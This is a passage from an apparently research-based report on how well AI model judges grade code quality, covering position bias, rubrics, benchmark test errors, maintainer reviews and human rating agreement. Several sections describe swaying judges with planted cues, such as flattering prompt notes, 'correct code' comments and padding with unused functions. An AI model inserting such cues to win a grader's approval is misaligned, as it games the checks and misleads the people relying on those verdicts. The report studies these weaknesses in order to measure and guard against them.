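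This method is also difficult to use against slop. Gerek and colleagues tell the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution can meet, because requiring one approach would exclude valid alternatives. An agent that follows this instruction would probably leave out the second criterion in the table above, since version 1 gives correct results without the helper. The instruction makes sense for a measure that they check against tests, but a rubric for slop needs criteria like the second one, so its author has to decide which of a project's conventions the code must follow.

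### A judge that can open the repository

An agent with tools could find the duplicated rule on its own. It could search the project for functions that tidy addresses, read `normalize_email`, check who calls it and run the tests. It can draw on the whole repository and give evidence, such as the file and line of the existing helper. An agent costs more to run, needs an environment in which the code runs, and can reach a different verdict on another run if it opens different files.

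The two rubric studies do not test such a judge directly, since their agent with tools writes the criteria and a second model without tools gives the verdict. Raghavendra and colleagues do compare several uses of repository access. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote sixteen patches, and each method had to pick one:

| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
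| At random | 39.6% |
| Agent writes tests and runs them | 49.0% |
| Judge reads the patch only | 50.2% |
| Agent writes a rubric, judge applies it | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

Access to the repository helped when the agent wrote a rubric, but tests written by the same model did no better than a judge that had never seen the repository. Tests have to run without errors and distinguish good patches from bad ones.

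Raghavendra and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to sort the rubric's objections to patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, itself a model judge, classed 54% of the objections as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because the criterion was too specific.

### Repeating and swapping

One basic way to check whether a verdict is stable is to give the judge the same prompt several times and count how often its verdicts match. When the judge is choosing between two answers and two runs disagree, one of the runs must be wrong. If two runs disagree on 30% of pairs, at least 15% of their verdicts are wrong. High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

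The second check is to swap the order of the two answers. A reliable judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks the same position instead, it has position bias, at least on that pair.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased toward answers in one position, as it would be if it always chose the first answer. Low position bias isn't enough either, since a judge that flips a coin has none on average but is useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found an example of a consistent but biased judge among the 21 they tested. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, yet answers in one position won about 69% of the time, although each answer had appeared equally often in both positions.

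Repeatability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent but doesn't add to its knowledge of code.

### Twelve cues, with the code unchanged

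Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, applied both checks to the CodeJudgeBench pairs and then tried to sway the judges. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (about four and three billion parameters), and a commercial model they call "GPT" or, in one place, "GPT Pro", without giving a version. They prompted each judge to solve the problem itself, compare both answers with its own solution, and name the better one.

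They tested twelve cues. One was the order of the answers. The other eleven were short notes in the prompt, always flattering or otherwise describing the first answer, and usually giving the second a contrasting description. Different notes said of the first answer that:

- it followed an expert handbook;
- 90% of developers preferred its style;
- it showed step-by-step reasoning;
- it had rich formatting and engaging trivia;
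- it belonged to "minority groups";
- it concentrated on the final answer;
- it came from a well-known model;
- it was a refined revision;
- it came from the judge's own model family;
- it had a confident, constructive tone;
- it was long and highly detailed.

The code stayed the same throughout. The table shows accuracy on code generation for some of the notes, when the correct answer came first and when it came second. The averages are simple means of the two figures.

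| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B: correct first | Correct second | Average | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: correct first | Correct second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Formatting and trivia | 64.0% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
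| Long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

Without any note, Qwen3-4B leaned towards the second answer and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B towards the first. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The note about length pushed both judges the other way, towards the answer described as concise.

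The averages hardly change, which suggests that the notes mostly affect which side a judge favours rather than how well it distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely distinguish them even without the notes. Someone who saw only the column with the correct answer first would think that praising an answer's tone had made a poor judge excellent.

Notes have more influence where the judge is less sure. On easy code repairs, the "refined revision" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 3 points when the correct answer came first and lowered it by about 2 when it came second. On hard repairs, the gain was 19 points and the loss was 18. In one code-generation example, the judge first rejected a correct solution because its shortcut might miss the best result. After a note said that this solution showed its reasoning, the judge chose it and called the same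 shortcut efficient, although the code had not changed.

The same notes can make an unreliable judge look dependable. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on only 58.6% of code-generation pairs. With the note about a confident tone, this rose to 86.1%, while its average accuracy stayed at chance.

For the GPT judge, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only with the correct answer first. On test generation, it fell from 77.46% without a note to 60.96% with the distracting note about formatting and trivia, and to 62.51% with the note about a well-known model. (The paper's introduction gives 62.51% as the result for distraction, but its detailed results assign that figure to the model's name.)

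A more serious problem with the GPT results is that the GPT judge's overall accuracy changes by the same amount as Qwen3-4B's, to the hundredth of a percentage point, for each of the eleven notes on each of the three tasks. With the distracting note on test generation, for example, Qwen3-4B falls from 58.43% to 41.93% and the GPT judge from 77.46% to 60.96%, a drop of 16.50 points in both cases. Two models tested separately would not produce 33 identical changes. Whatever the cause, these figures are not independent evidence that a large commercial model reacts to such notes as a small one does.

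CodeJudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, so none of these results measures how well a judge recognises maintainable code. Both answers in a pair may be slop, or neither may be. The experiments show that irrelevant text can sway small judges even when one answer is demonstrably wrong. Judges may be easier to sway when both versions work and the difference is a matter of degree, as with the two e-mail functions. The larger effects on hard pairs suggest this, but the benchmark cannot confirm it or measure how large the effect would be.

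### Changes inside the code

A note in the prompt is fairly easy to remove. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, 2025) put their cues in the code itself, without altering what it does. They asked six judges whether human solutions to contest problems, some correct and some incorrect, were correct. The solutions were in five programming languages. They then changed the code in six ways: a comment saying it is correct, one saying an expert wrote it, one saying a beginner wrote it, comments that misdescribe the task, random variable names, and functions that the program never calls.

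Every model that Moon and colleagues tested as a judge changed some of its verdicts. When they added the comment "correct code" to Python solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 82.8% of the correct ones, up from 64.2%, but rejected only 65.3% of the incorrect ones, down from 80.7%. Misleading comments had the opposite effect, reducing GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions from 86.5% to 59.8%.

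Two of the changes are more relevant to slop. Replacing meaningful names with random strings of 24 letters generally made the judges more favourable, and so did adding enough unused functions. One unused function had no clear effect, but eight, which made the Python programs about six times as long, raised the share of correct solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 79.7% to 89.3% and lowered the share of incorrect ones it recognised from 63.5% to 46.7%. Both changes make code harder to maintain, yet they made a judge more willing to call it correct. Moon and colleagues did not ask the judges about maintainability, and a judge might well mark the same padding down if the prompt did. But if a team asks for one overall score, the model has to weigh correctness and maintainability together, and padding could raise the correctness part of the score while lowering the rest.

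### Are larger models steadier?

The judges in Moon and colleagues' study are all old by now, and the open models in *Bias in the Loop* are tiny, so stronger models might be harder to fool. There is good evidence that the order of answers, at least, affects them less. In CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge and the one least affected by swapping the order.

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with models released up to March 2026. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer:

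| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Strong models tend to have less position bias, though GPT-5.4 has six times as much as its smaller version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than its predecessor. The difference between strong and weak models is clearer on difficult questions. When the order of the answers was swapped, Llama 3.3 70B reversed its verdict on 7.7% of general chat questions and 25.3% of harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed theirs less often on the harder questions than on the chat questions.

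These were general benchmarks that included some coding but did not test code quality. Norman and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made some of them perform worse. But more reasoning does not always make a model more consistent. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the share of yes-or-no answers that varied across five runs rose from 4.8% to 6.9%.

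The evidence that larger models are harder to sway is much weaker for cues other than the order of the answers. In Moon and colleagues' study, misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was also more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. Perhaps the larger models paid more attention to the comments. Encouragingly, Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they tested chat answers, not padded code. The strongest judges of late 2026 will probably withstand a swap in order better than those of 2024, but they may still be swayed by a confident comment or a few hundred unused lines. A team can test this by adding such comments or lines to copies of a file from its own code.

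### Which safeguards catch which errors

An order swap keeps position bias from deciding the result, because a verdict counts only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. For example, if Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts in the two orders were independent when it was given the note about a confident tone, they would conflict on about 85% of code-generation pairs, and the swap would immediately reveal the problem.

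That works only because Zhao and colleagues left the note attached to the first position. A comment inside the code moves with the code, so a judge misled by it will choose the same answer in both orders, and the swap will make the mistake look like a stable verdict.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces random errors. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of being right on each run, the majority of three runs is right about 90% of the time. If it is instead always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the others, three runs take three times the compute and are no more accurate. Real judges fall in between, so repetition helps most on close pairs and doesn't fix errors the judge makes every time.

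To reduce the effect of cues inside the code, a team can remove author names and claims of correctness before judging. Removing all comments goes too far, because a judge of slop should notice comments that narrate the code. It also makes judgments of correctness slightly less accurate. In CodeJudgeBench, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3% without comments. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before it judged. This roughly halved the average effect of the cues on incorrect code, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but lowered it only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct code. Accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

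Abstention means giving no verdict when repeats or swaps disagree. Zhao and colleagues recommend sending these cases to a compiler, tests, static analysis or a person, though they did not test how many errors this would catch. Tests can settle disputes about correctness, but they cannot show which of two e-mail functions is better if both pass, so most undecided cases about slop need a person.

A judge's accuracy also has to be reported with how often it fails to give a usable verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B gave one for only 44.4% of the pairs, and its accuracy figures exclude the rest. It often failed because it kept writing until it hit the length limit.

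## What are graders checked against, and how reliable is that standard?

Having a grader judge the same code again, or swapping the order of two answers, shows whether it is consistent. Researchers check whether its verdicts are right by comparing them with a reference standard, usually a test suite, a maintainer's decision to merge, ratings from several readers, or the later history of the code. Errors in the standard can make a grader look better or worse than it is.

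| Standard | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Whether the code gives the expected results | The tests may be wrong, and they ignore maintainability |
| Merge decision | Whether a maintainer accepted the change | Maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides the code |
| Pooled ratings | The middle or average opinion of several readers | One number hides how far the readers disagreed |
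| Later outcomes | Whether people edited, fixed or reverted the code | The result depends heavily on how researchers count |

### Errors in test suites

Most of the model-judge experiments described above used tests to decide which code was correct, which is reasonable only if the tests are sound. The benchmark SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real projects and checks solutions with tests that the model never sees. In eight months, the pass rate of the leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

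An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to each project's code investigated every flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

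Good code can fail because some tests require an implementation detail that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers chose inadequate checking as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for only 4.1%.

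Broken tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of the benchmark, then at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that it passed. It may have written incomplete code that passed weak tests, happened to meet an unstated requirement, or reproduced the original solution from its training data.

A smaller experiment shows that it can be hard to tell whether the code or the task is at fault. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Claude Opus 4 each make three attempts at a Python program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. All nine programs failed the test of similarity scores. The prompt asked for a score "for each pair of species", and some models also compared each species with itself. Szych and Schwerk count this as a logical mistake but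 concede that the wording invited it. The static analysis tool SonarQube gave every program an A for security, reliability and maintainability, although only two of the nine ran without manual repairs.

### What maintainers would merge

Code can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to maintain it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions, as they would on GitHub.

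The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions to the same kind of task. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. On average over the five models, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate with this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

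The adjustment is sensible, but it makes an assumption about the maintainers' mistakes. Let *m* be the share of changes that deserve merging, and *f* the share of undeserving changes that maintainers approve anyway. Then:

approval rate = 0.68 × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*)

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if *f* is zero. If *f* were 10%, a raw approval rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes deserved merging, rather than the 50% that division gives. *f* is probably small for code that plainly doesn't work, since the maintainers judged almost none of the 31 changes that had failed the tests to be valid. It may be larger for code that works but is hard to maintain. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from 47 changes. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and dividing the raw 34% by those limits gives a range of 42% to 62%.

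Some of the rejected human changes may have fallen short of the projects' current standards, since the issues were old and a project's standards can rise after it merges a change. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so METR could not measure how often two maintainers of the same project disagree.

METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the agents could do. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally do, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. METR found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release. All five models are now well behind the strongest, so the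 size of the gap today is unknown.

For slop, the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes matter more than the total number of rejections. They could reject a change because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions). Only poor quality counts as slop in this report. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in quality than the Anthropic models' code, and the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality.

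### Merge decisions already on record

Paying maintainers to review code is expensive, so researchers often use the decisions that GitHub has already recorded. These are much harder to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed, and read 717 of them closely. Among 353 rejections, they found the following:

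| Apparent reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The change failed a check or did not work | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or inactivity | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

A grader that flagged all the pull requests in the top row and no others would have made no mistake about the code, but its recall measured against rejections would be 36%. Excluding the rejections with no visible reason would raise that to only 53%. The table also has no row for code that works but is badly written, so such code may well be among the unexplained rejections.

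The mix of reasons for rejecting pull requests differed between agents. Clear failures made up 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex and 24.2% for Devin, which had far more pull requests rejected for workflow reasons. A simple comparison of the two agents' rejection rates would therefore partly reflect differences between the projects that use them.

Merged pull requests are not reliably good examples either, because a merge doesn't show that the maintainer found nothing to improve. In 15.4% of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues read, a reviewer had asked for revisions or added commits before merging. A grader that reads the final version of such a pull request is partly grading the reviewer's work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) applied the Python checker Pylint to 239 merged changes meant to improve code structure. More than half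 (129) introduced at least one new warning, although 73 of these also removed old ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube on projects before and after merging 1,210 bug fixes by agents. Warnings from these tools don't prove that the code is slop.

A grader can predict merge decisions without recognising good code. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but 55% of their performance improvements, so a grader that recognised only the type of task would predict merges better than chance. Merge decisions also depend on who submits the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests from 2014, long before coding agents, in which an author's earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

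### When several people rate the same code

Ratings avoid these problems because researchers can ask about the code directly. Szych and Schwerk, for instance, asked volunteer developers how much they agreed with 14 statements about each program, including that it was not overengineered and that its functions would be easy to modify. Raters give different answers, so researchers usually combine all the ratings of an item into a single value, such as the median, called a pooled label. They then report how closely a judge agrees with that label.

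*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined three sets of ratings that earlier studies had used to test judges. In one, three people had rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of code, and in another, six people had rated each of 400 commit messages. Only the third is about code itself. In it, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 Java methods from 1 to 5, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.23. A method that all nine rated 3 can have the same median as one with ratings spread from 1 to 5, so a study that keeps only the median treats both as equally certain.

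Pooling people's ratings can also make a judge look better than a person. Suppose each rating is the code's true quality plus a random error, and that both have a variance of 1. The correlation between two people's ratings is then 0.50. If we compare one person with the average of eight others, most of the eight errors cancel out and the correlation rises to 1/√(2 × 1.125), or 0.67. A judge that makes errors as large as a person's would also reach 0.67 against the average of all nine people. Comparing that 0.67 with the 0.50 between two people would wrongly suggest that the judge is better than a person.

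He and colleagues correct for this by holding out one rater at a time and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the others. On readability, Mistral Large, the original study's best commercial judge, had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, which seemed better than the students' 0.23. With the correction, a held-out student scored 0.40. The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 is not statistically significant, so the judge may be as good as a student, but it no longer appears to be better.

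They also group the items by how much the raters agreed, because an average over all items mixes clear cases with disputed ones. For readability, a method is high-consensus if at least five of the nine students gave it the median rating, and partial-consensus if three or four did. Nine other methods had less agreement and are too few to analyse alone.

| Alpha for readability | All 124 methods | High consensus (59) | Partial consensus (56) |
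|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Held-out student with the others' median | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large with the pooled label | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The three newer models scored significantly below the held-out student overall. In nine comparisons across the three sets of ratings, none of them beat the older judge more than four times. The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies had picked them as the best of several on the same data, and He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked for those judges. Stronger models have also appeared since.

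CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which combine several verdicts from the small model GPT-5.4-mini, rated readability about as well as a held-out student. But SE-Jury did very badly at rating how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, with an alpha of −0.04. A judge's success on one kind of rating therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

### The trouble with disputed items

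AI judges sometimes seem to do best on items where human raters disagree most. When all three raters gave different scores for how well a description of code covered its content, GPT-4-turbo still reached an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label, while held-out raters had an alpha of about zero.

The way the researchers select these items explains the judge's lead. They choose items on which these particular raters disagree, which guarantees poor agreement among the raters, but they don't use the judge's scores in the selection. If the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, an additional rater who answers 3 matches the median exactly, even if the 3 was a guess. He et al. tested this explanation by putting one human in the judge's place and selecting the items on which the other two disagreed. That human led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same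 items.

On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's alpha for explaining the reason was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters. A held-out rater reached 0.57. Each message had six raters, so three could be used to select the disputed messages and the other three to measure agreement. With this split, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

For a single overall score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. It measures how far a judge's rating lies from each person's, and compares this with the distance for a random scorer and the distance between people:

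HCA = Σ *w* × (random distance − judge's distance) / Σ *w* × (random distance − distance between people)

A score of 0 means a grader is no better than random, and 1 means it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. An item's weight *w* is the average distance between a random scorer and the raters, minus the average distance between the raters themselves, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose three people rate an item on a five-point scale where all ratings are equally common. If they all give a 5, they are 0 points apart and a random scorer is on average 2 points away, so the item has a weight of 2. If they give 1, 3 and 5, they are on average 2.67 points apart and the random scorer is only 1.73 points away, so the item has a weight of 0.

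The random scorer and the humans are so close on readability that HCA can barely distinguish the judges. Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 1.01, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.85, and the small Mistral 7B scored 0.61, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.89. These ratings can't support a ranking, so Claude 3 Sonnet's score doesn't show that it reads code as well as a person.

Some other groups of readers agree more. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Java developers with similar backgrounds showed mostly moderate to good agreement, especially on specific matters such as nesting and length, and less on whether code followed familiar patterns. That study used a different statistic, so its figures can't be compared with the 0.23, and it cautions that such agreement may exist only within one company or like-minded group. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of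 Code Understandability* (2023), early-career developers agreed little on which classes were problematic. A team that wants to know whether a judge matches its standards should therefore ask its own developers. The Java methods in the readability set also come from a panel published in 2018, before language models wrote production code, so even perfect agreement on them would be weak evidence about AI slop.

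### What happens to the code later

Developers might fix, revert or rewrite code sooner if it is hard to maintain. Tracking when they do seems more objective than asking for opinions, but researchers still have to decide which changes to count.

Kraishan's comparison of five agents, mentioned earlier for its revert rates, also measured churn:

churn = 100 × (later commits to the pull request's most-changed file within 90 days) / (lines changed in the pull request)

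Claude Code's median churn, measured as later commits per 100 changed lines, was about a tenth of the human median (0.5 against 5.3), but nearly all of that difference could come from the length of the pull requests rather than the stability of the code. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, and the human median was 52, so three later commits would give a churn of 0.6 for the longer change and 5.8 for the shorter one. Claude Code's pull requests had only negligibly fewer later commits than those by humans. Churn per line would be a particularly bad standard for a slop grader, because an agent could improve its score by padding its code.

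Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the same file. This method misses cases where developers rewrote the code without saying so, and it may count a revert of somebody else's change to that file.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked how far such choices can change a result. They followed the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and measured how long each line lasted before someone changed or deleted it. They report hazard ratios, which compare how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment. A ratio of 0.8 means that agent lines are 20% less likely to change, and 1.5 that they are 50% more likely. Here are their estimates for Devin, after they had removed third-party and automatically generated code:

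| How they counted | Hazard ratio for Devin |
|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests with at least eight months of history | 1.70 |
| Each line counts once, compared only with human code in the same repository | 1.06 |

Depending on the row, Devin's code has a longer lifespan than human code, a much shorter one, or about the same. One pull request contains 41.7% of Devin's lines and has hardly changed, so it dominates the first row and is absent from the fourth.

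One commit often changes hundreds of lines in a repository, so these lines are not independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 around the 0.90, but allowing for grouping by repository widens it to 0.43 to 1.89. Rahman and colleagues tried 22 ways of comparing Devin with humans across repositories. Fifteen showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner when lines were treated as independent, but only three did after allowing for grouping, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels. None of the 22 comparisons within repositories showed a difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and human code, so these comparisons could have detected only a very large difference.

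The combined result for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code is steadier. The estimate was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses, meaning that their code lasted longer, mostly because of Copilot. Lines also have to be tracked carefully. When Rahman and colleagues checked 300 lines by hand, a tracker that followed line numbers was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a change, because inserting a line changes the number of every line below it. A tracker that followed the line itself was right in 99%.

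This doesn't show that the longer-lasting code is better, because people change good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it or dares to touch it. Researchers therefore try to separate fixes from other changes, usually by reading commit messages, and the results again depend on the method. Keyword rules agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.38, while three language models reached 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as the agreement between two people. An earlier study by Xia and Miller had found more corrective changes to agent code, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language-model labels, and neither differed significantly from 1.

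*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted only follow-up fixes that the researchers had verified, and found that the odds of one were 1.62 times as high after an agent's merge as after a human's. This doesn't contradict the survival results, since code can need more fixes and still change less often overall. At merge time, the merges that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others, and the clearest warning sign was the number of commits they had taken. If the code itself is as weak a predictor as the signals the study tested, no grader that works at merge time can do well against this standard, even if it recognises slop well.

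A controlled experiment like Patel and colleagues' avoids much of this problem, because neither a project's popularity nor the choice of tasks can explain a difference. The result still depends on who makes the later change.

### How to validate a grader

METR's study had blind reviewers and human-written controls but only one reader per change. The readability ratings had nine readers but no AI-written code. A sound study would combine their strengths, in roughly these steps:

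1. Choose one question and the right people to answer it. "Would this be easy to extend?" is better than "Is this good?", and the raters should be developers who maintain similar code. If the question is about maintainability, check the tests first and use only code that works.

2. Include human-written code for comparable tasks, of similar size. It shows how often the raters reject work that a project has accepted, and how often the grader flags code that no model wrote.

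3. Hide who wrote each piece. Remove signatures and tool names, show the items in random order, and keep the grader's verdict from the raters. Since a model's style can still give it away, ask the raters afterwards to guess the author.

4. Have several people rate every item independently, and publish the individual ratings. If disagreement is mostly random error, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* ratings as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. With *r* = 0.23, three raters give about 0.47, five give 0.60 and nine give 0.73. If the raters simply want different things from code, more of them will make the average steadier without making it right for anyone in particular.

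5. Compare the grader with a held-out rater, separately for clear and disputed items. He and colleagues recommend leaving disputed items to people, and claiming that a judge can replace them only for the tasks and levels of consensus where it has proved reliable.

6. Test on projects that played no part in writing the prompt, choosing the rubric or setting the threshold. Otherwise the grader may only have learned the habits of a few maintainers, a real danger with a collection as lopsided as Raskin and colleagues'. Calculate the uncertainty by project, because a thousand files from three projects are still only three projects.

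7. Repeat the study for each new generation of models, both those that write the code and those that judge it. Keep some of the old items each time. If a grader's agreement with people falls on new code but not on the old items, the code has changed in a way that the grader misses. If it falls on both, the fault probably lies with the new judge or with a change in the raters' standards, and having the raters score some old items again will help to tell which.

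## How closely do model graders match developers' judgments of quality?

Two studies reached nearly opposite results. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 model judges could predict which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen. The best were right only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer judges with software engineers on whether an agent's work met specific criteria. Each judge agreed with an engineer on 85 or 86% of the verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did (85%).

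One possible explanation is that models can check stated requirements but are worse at judging taste, context outside the prompt, and how well code will accommodate later changes. Much of what makes code slop belongs to the second group, so whether this is true matters to a team that wants a model to find slop. But the two studies also differ in whose opinion they treated as correct and in how old their judge models were.

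### Predicting a developer's choice

Mittal and colleagues' method, TRACE, used about 500 pairs of AI answers for each of three kinds of work: completions at the cursor in a code editor, edits to a selected piece of code, and chat answers that contain code. A developer had picked one answer from each pair. The judges included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, as well as four models trained specifically to judge and two small reward models, which give each answer a numerical score.

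The order of the two answers can affect a judge's choice (position bias), except for reward models, which score each answer separately. The paper therefore reports two accuracy figures. Lenient accuracy leaves out every pair on which the judge changed its choice when the answers were swapped, and strict accuracy counts those pairs as errors. For example, the specialised judge Atla Selene 1 made the same choice in both orders on only 181 of 500 chat pairs, and matched the user on 122 of those. Its lenient accuracy is 122/181, or 67.4%, and its strict accuracy is 122/500, or 24.4%.

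A strict accuracy below 50% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. A judge that flipped a coin each time would make the same choice in both orders on half the pairs and be right on half of those, for a strict accuracy of 25%. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 0. The margin of 6 to 18 points over chance comes from the lenient figure:

| Kind of work | Best lenient accuracy | Best strict accuracy | Majority of human annotators |
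|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 83.3% |
| Edits | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 47.0% (PairRM) | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 57.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 70.0% |

On edits, the judges may predict developers' preferences barely better than chance. Skywork Critic scored 56.1% on 285 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 62%. Luck probably raised that score, since it is the highest of 13.

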